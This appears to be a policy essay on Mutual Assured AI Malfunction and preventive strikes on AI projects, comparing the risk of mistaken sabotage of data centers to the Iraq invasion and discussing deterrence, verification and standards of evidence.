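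Commentators now tend to cite Ukraine alongside Libya as a country that suffered for giving up nuclear weapons. Fair Observer's *Which Countries Are on the Brink of Going Nuclear* suggests that Ukraine's former arsenal might have deterred Russia in 2014 and 2022. But Our World in Data does not count Ukraine as having possessed nuclear weapons, because Ukraine never had operational control of the Soviet warheads on its territory. It would have had to gain control of them and maintain them against the wishes of Russia and the United States. Ukraine is still a closer comparison than Iraq for Poland and South Korea, whose security rests on American promises, because it gave up the warheads in return for assurances that Russia later broke.

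## What a mistaken strike on an AI project would teach rivals

The choice between attacking early and waiting for better evidence now comes up in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, recommends that the American government run an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report and worked on national security under President Obama, thinks the options should include strikes on Chinese data centers. But Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to a French article, *Un ancien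 responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

Stokes was giving a research organization's advice, not announcing American policy. Huaqiao Wang, a Chinese-language news site in Canada, reports a warning from the American military analyst William Hartung that attacking data centers over what China might later do with them would be extremely reckless. The United States invaded Iraq based on a similar forecast, which was wrong.

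### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for threatening AI projects is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning in answer to critics. A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could invent weapons faster than anyone else and might even overcome nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not trust a promise of restraint, so they would sabotage the project first. A government that expected sabotage would hesitate to pursue superintelligence for itself alone.

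The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, but under that doctrine states threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM they threaten to disable a rival's AI project before anyone has used it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They call this preemption, though by the usual definition it is a preventive strike.

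Sabotage would escalate by degrees. A state might begin by covertly degrading a rival's training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model, and end by physically attacking data centers. The early steps are meant to show how alarmed the rival's opponents are while it can still stop. For the arrangement to stay stable, its supporters want states to do several things:

- Tie the threat to especially dangerous activities. Their main example is an "intelligence recursion," in which large numbers of AI systems design their own successors without human researchers.
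- Keep projects vulnerable, by not hardening them in ways that would look like a drastic escalation, and put data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- Discuss red lines and the steps of escalation with rivals in advance, and revise them as the technology changes.
- Check what data centers are doing, for example by verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect them, so that nobody sabotages a site that only runs consumer services.

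The last measure shows that MAIM's authors foresaw mistaken strikes.

### Whether the threat would work

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was the first detailed critique for RAND, an American research organization. Mazarr later summarized its objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced work depends on a limited number of enormous data centers, poorly guarded companies and a fragile supply of chips. The two sides are considering different goals. Crippling a country's whole AI industry might take hundreds of strikes, while delaying one project might take a single successful cyberattack.

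The attacker would still have to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, or even on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. That is a fair answer to critics who expect MAIM to work like nuclear deterrence, but a saboteur would still fear being identified.

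Rehman and his coauthors also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a government that stops its AI project loses it just as surely as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose a project costs 20 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. If sabotage destroys the project and does no other harm, starting it is worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is above 80 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would be useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection, it might choose less dangerous methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. That last benefit is doubtful, because Saddam's resistance to inspectors also seemed to reveal his intentions, and the impression was misleading.

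In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) estimates the odds that MAIM would work if the United States led in AI. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would act forcefully enough to delay American work by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These are one analyst's judgments, but they show that MAIM can fail at several points even if each is more likely than not to hold.

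In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what affects a state's risk of starting a preventive war. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI, they argue that a state is most likely to attack when it expects a large shift in power to leave it exposed to a hostile rival and believes that force would prevent its decline without doing it unacceptable harm. American leaders in 2003 feared an Iraqi bomb and expected an easy victory, so both conditions seemed to be met. Governments that believe in superintelligence may fear a far larger shift in power, but attacking China or the United States would also do the attacker far more harm than the invasion of Iraq was expected to do.

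Rivals may not want to attack. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, includes a paper by Karl Mueller on how to avert preventive attacks. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting China to copy the technology and put it to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy the technology they hoped to copy.

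### How easily a rival could misread the signs

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold explains how such a mistake could happen. American intelligence might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing for superintelligence, when China was actually preparing a national cloud computing service. American intelligence might also miss a real advance, because chips and data centers are fairly easy to count but progress also depends on better algorithms and data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost much less than its American competitors.

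Arnold adds that the spying needed to watch a rival's progress can also be used to steal its technology, so a government has good reason to shut out foreign observers even if it is keeping to an agreement. It may also spread false information to seem further behind than it is. Each side might then strike first out of fear that the other was about to.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they argue that the race for superintelligence would make rivals suspicious with or without MAIM. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to notice it and respond. They are right that a government could panic without a doctrine, but a doctrine of sabotage would also give officials prepared plans and a reason to use them early. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

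Critics also disagree with MAIM's defenders about how clear a red line has to be. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists a clearly communicated red line among the conditions for deterrence and finds that MAIM does not yet meet them all. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. But a government knows when it is attacking a power grid, whereas an AI company could drift into a recursion by automating a little more of its research each month, without anyone deciding to cross a line. CNAS likewise warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither a single event nor something outsiders could observe.

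### What counts as abstaining

A state that gives up nuclear weapons can close its enrichment plant and buy reactor fuel abroad, but one that gives up the race for superintelligence still wants data centers, because its banks, hospitals and shops depend on them. It will probably also want commercial AI services that run on the same chips.

The attacks on Amazon's data centers in 2026 showed how much ordinary business depends on such sites. Iran sent drones against American data centers in the Gulf the day after the United States and Israel began bombing it, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with* (2026) reports that in July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed the hub with cruise missiles. In September, Amazon said it could not restart several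 sites in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that some customers lost their data for good.

Iran was retaliating in a war, not trying to stop an AI project, so these attacks do not test MAIM. But they show that drones can put a large data center out of use for more than six months, and that this also harms its customers.

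The inequality used earlier, in which a government builds if its benefit exceeds the penalty for building, can be adapted to a suspected AI project. Let r be the chance that a rival's intelligence services raise the alarm about a real bid for dominance, and m the chance that they mistakenly raise it about ordinary business. Let d be the chance that an attack follows an alarm, and L the loss from an attack. If a finished project is safe from attack, the penalty for making the bid is

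(r − m) × d × L

In the table, the benefit of making the bid is again 15, d is 0.5 and L is 100. The numbers are illustrative.

| Case | r | m | Penalty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals can tell the two apart | 0.8 | 0.1 | 35 | Abstain |
| Ordinary data centers look like a bid for dominance | 0.8 | 0.6 | 10 | Make the bid |
| States learn to hide their projects | 0.3 | 0.1 | 10 | Make the bid |

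A mistaken strike on a commercial data center would suggest to other governments with large cloud industries that they face a high risk of attack even if they don't seek dominance. Staying out of the race would then look less safe. They could not reduce the risk by keeping their computing capacity far below the level that might provoke a strike unless they were willing to give up much of their digital economy. They could open their data centers to inspectors, but the strike would have made them more reluctant to give a rival a list of targets.

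The table probably overstates the penalty for covert sabotage, which might set a government back a few months. It may also understate the benefit of winning, since the argument for MAIM rests on the assumption that the winner could dominate everyone else. Correcting either error would make the bid more attractive.

### Whether a finished project is safe from attack

Mazarr thinks superintelligence, like a finished nuclear bomb, might protect the state that built it from attack. The threat of sabotage would therefore encourage a state to finish building it before its rivals struck.

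James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-protected nuclear arsenal in a single strike or block every way of delivering a bomb. Submarines and mobile launchers are hard to find, and nobody could test a complete plan against them in advance. If he is right, a country with AGI would remain as vulnerable to nuclear retaliation as before, and its rivals would have less reason to attack it early. But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, which may be wrong.

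A mistaken strike is most dangerous when other states believe that a state that finishes its project will be safe from attack. In the earlier case, such a strike raised the chance of attack on a state that abstains to 20 percent. If a finished project faces only a 2 percent chance of attack, the penalty for building is 10.8, and the government builds. If a finished project is as likely to be attacked as one discovered halfway, the penalty is 30, and the government abstains.

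An AI project may also reach a point where attacking it is useless rather than too dangerous. The finished model is a set of numbers, called weights, that can be copied to other data centers. Once that happens, destroying the building where the model was trained no longer eliminates the model, although its owner still needs chips to run it.

### Burying, scattering and hiding computers

Israel's bombing of Osirak led Saddam to build in secret. Whether an AI developer could do the same depends on how much computing it needs. Hendrycks and Khoja think the largest data centers use too much hardware and give off too much heat to be moved underground easily. Delaney says the United States might continue developing AI in hardened underground sites or by spreading a training run over many places, but he expects this to take so much time and money that China could catch up.

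AI research is easier to hide than the training of a very large model. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic improvements behind two leading models with no more computing power than a handful of advanced chips provides. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. AI systems do a growing share of AI research, which could leave fewer people who know about a secret project and might expose it.

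Some of the alternatives to MAIM would also make projects harder to attack. Mazarr proposes a Resilient Equilibrium, in which states disperse, harden and conceal parts of their AI industry so that nobody expects a first strike to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead. Mazarr wants the best possible intelligence on rival AI programs, but his plan rules out attacking them, so a wrong estimate would be less likely to cause a mistaken strike.

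Both plans conflict with MAIM, which depends on projects staying visible and vulnerable. A government that scatters its computers to survive an attack looks much like one preparing to break an agreement, just as the Iraqi army's movements to avoid cruise missiles looked like attempts to hide banned weapons. Hardening a known data center and keeping spare copies of important data would cause less suspicion than secret construction. But after a mistaken strike, few governments would put reassuring their rivals ahead of protecting their own projects.

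Hendrycks and Khoja chose Iran as their comparison in September 2025. It has since become a warning, because inspectors have lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. Likewise, a rival's best researchers and models might survive an attack on a data center, and the attacker could end up knowing less about them than before.

### Where the comparison with Iraq fails

Iraq could not hurt the United States at home, but China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so a mistaken strike by one on the other could start a war before any other state had time to draw a lesson from it. Few other countries could compete to build superintelligence anyway. The most important reaction would probably be the victim's, which makes the record of strikes on nuclear programs a better guide than the reactions of Libya or North Korea to the invasion of Iraq.

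Private companies also do most AI development, and outsiders can learn more about it than they could about Saddam's laboratories, because the companies sell their models to the public and leading Chinese firms publish the weights of many of theirs. This openness should make some mistakes less likely, but it also means that a strike would remove less of a rival's capability, since competitors can learn from published methods and run copied weights. Libya could end its nuclear program by shipping out its centrifuges, but a government that gave up an AI program could not prove in the same way that it had kept no copies.

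Stealing a rival's model weights could make sabotage less necessary. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggested that such theft could count as maiming the rival's project, because it narrows the gap between the two sides. Wildeford and Delaney see the ease of such theft as a reason to doubt that anyone will gain a decisive lead. But Delaney notes that China might not have enough chips to compete even with the same models.

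The invasion of Iraq was public, and so was the failure to find weapons there. But if a state covertly sabotaged an AI project, nobody else might ever learn of it, let alone that it had hit the wrong target. Unacknowledged sabotage would teach other governments little, which is an advantage of secrecy. It would also prevent the attacker from learning from its mistake, since the attacker could go on believing that it had stopped a bid for dominance.

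Secrecy can also lead a government to see attacks that never happened. Fearon observes that when a military system fails, its owners may not know whether an enemy penetrated it or they made an error. He thinks this could make all sides more cautious about starting a war. But AI developers who expected sabotage might blame a rival for an ordinary failed training run and retaliate.

### Clearing an innocent state

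Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed, partly because it had destroyed the records. An AI developer could avoid that problem by keeping records that it cannot later alter. Scher, who works at MIRI, mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's software as one possibility. His paper catalogs 28 mechanisms for verifying an international halt to some kinds of AI research, and several of them could help clear a suspected project:

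- Inspectors could interview researchers and visit suspected sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows such visits, but no state has ever demanded one.
- Auditors could work full-time inside leading companies, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978.
- AI systems could review a company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect its secrets.
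- Whistleblowers could receive money and asylum for their families. An American program for reporting financial crimes has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Scher thinks whistleblowers and traditional intelligence work would do the most to find covert projects. Other mechanisms, especially those that check how chips are being used, still need a lot of research. He considers secret data centers the hardest problem and is unsure how well verification would work overall. Inspectors could clear every declared site and still be unable to show that a country had no others. UN inspectors in Iraq were in this position in March 2003.

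Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon and Mueller, see a further obstacle in how alike military and civilian AI are. Inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel and require military systems to carry recognizable marks, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. These marks would lower m in the inequality. They would help less against a recursion, the danger that most worries MAIM's supporters, because it could begin in a commercial laboratory with no military hardware.

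### Promises to those who comply

A state that threatens sabotage must also convince rivals that it will leave them alone if they stop short of the red line. Preparing the sabotage makes that promise harder to believe, a dilemma that also slowed the negotiations with Libya. Mazarr would drop the threat and have the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, and treats these commitments as a base for further measures. Mueller's paper adds rewards such as shared technology, which a rival would lose by attacking.

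The state in the lead also has to reassure its rivals. Delaney considers whether the United States could require its AI models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to train a successor without the same rule. He doubts that anything the United States did beforehand would bind it once it was dominant, because other countries could no longer put pressure on it. Gaddafi similarly had little leverage after he shipped away his centrifuges. Here, though, the weaker state does not have to disarm first, and China would keep its nuclear weapons whatever the United States promised.

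CNAS reports that the two governments' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

### How much evidence to require

According to Huaqiao Wang's account of an online event in September, Stokes wants the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence would justify action against a Chinese AI project. Setting the standard before a crisis makes sense because officials under pressure may otherwise settle for whatever evidence they have.

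A higher standard of evidence would make mistaken strikes less likely. Suppose one in 20 suspicious projects is a real bid for dominance, and an intelligence source raises the alarm about 80 percent of real bids and 10 percent of innocent projects. If the attacker acts on one alarm, about 70 percent of its targets will be innocent. If it waits for a second alarm from an equally accurate source that errs independently of the first, the share falls to about 23 percent.

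An attacker that waits for both sources to agree will catch only 64 percent of real bids. But the chance of a false alarm about an innocent project falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, so the penalty for making a bid drops only slightly, from 35 to 31.5. In this example, the attacker loses a tenth of its deterrent and avoids nine out of ten attacks on innocent projects. The gain disappears if both sources make the same error, for instance because they rely on the same defector or mistake a large order of chips for a secret program.

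Politics can also lower the standard of evidence, a lesson some people concerned with AI safety draw from Iraq. A group of officials and writers had wanted to overthrow Saddam since the 1990s, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave them influence they had lacked, though Iraq had not carried out the attacks. An AI disaster that killed many people could likewise empower whichever faction already had a drastic plan, even one only loosely related to the disaster, and that faction might carry it out badly. This argument rests on one case, and the same shock could just as well produce an agreement to stop the race. Still, the argument may be a reason for governments to settle their rules of evidence while nobody is demanding an attack. President Bush demanded firmer evidence about Syria's reactor in 2007 than he had about Iraq in 2003.
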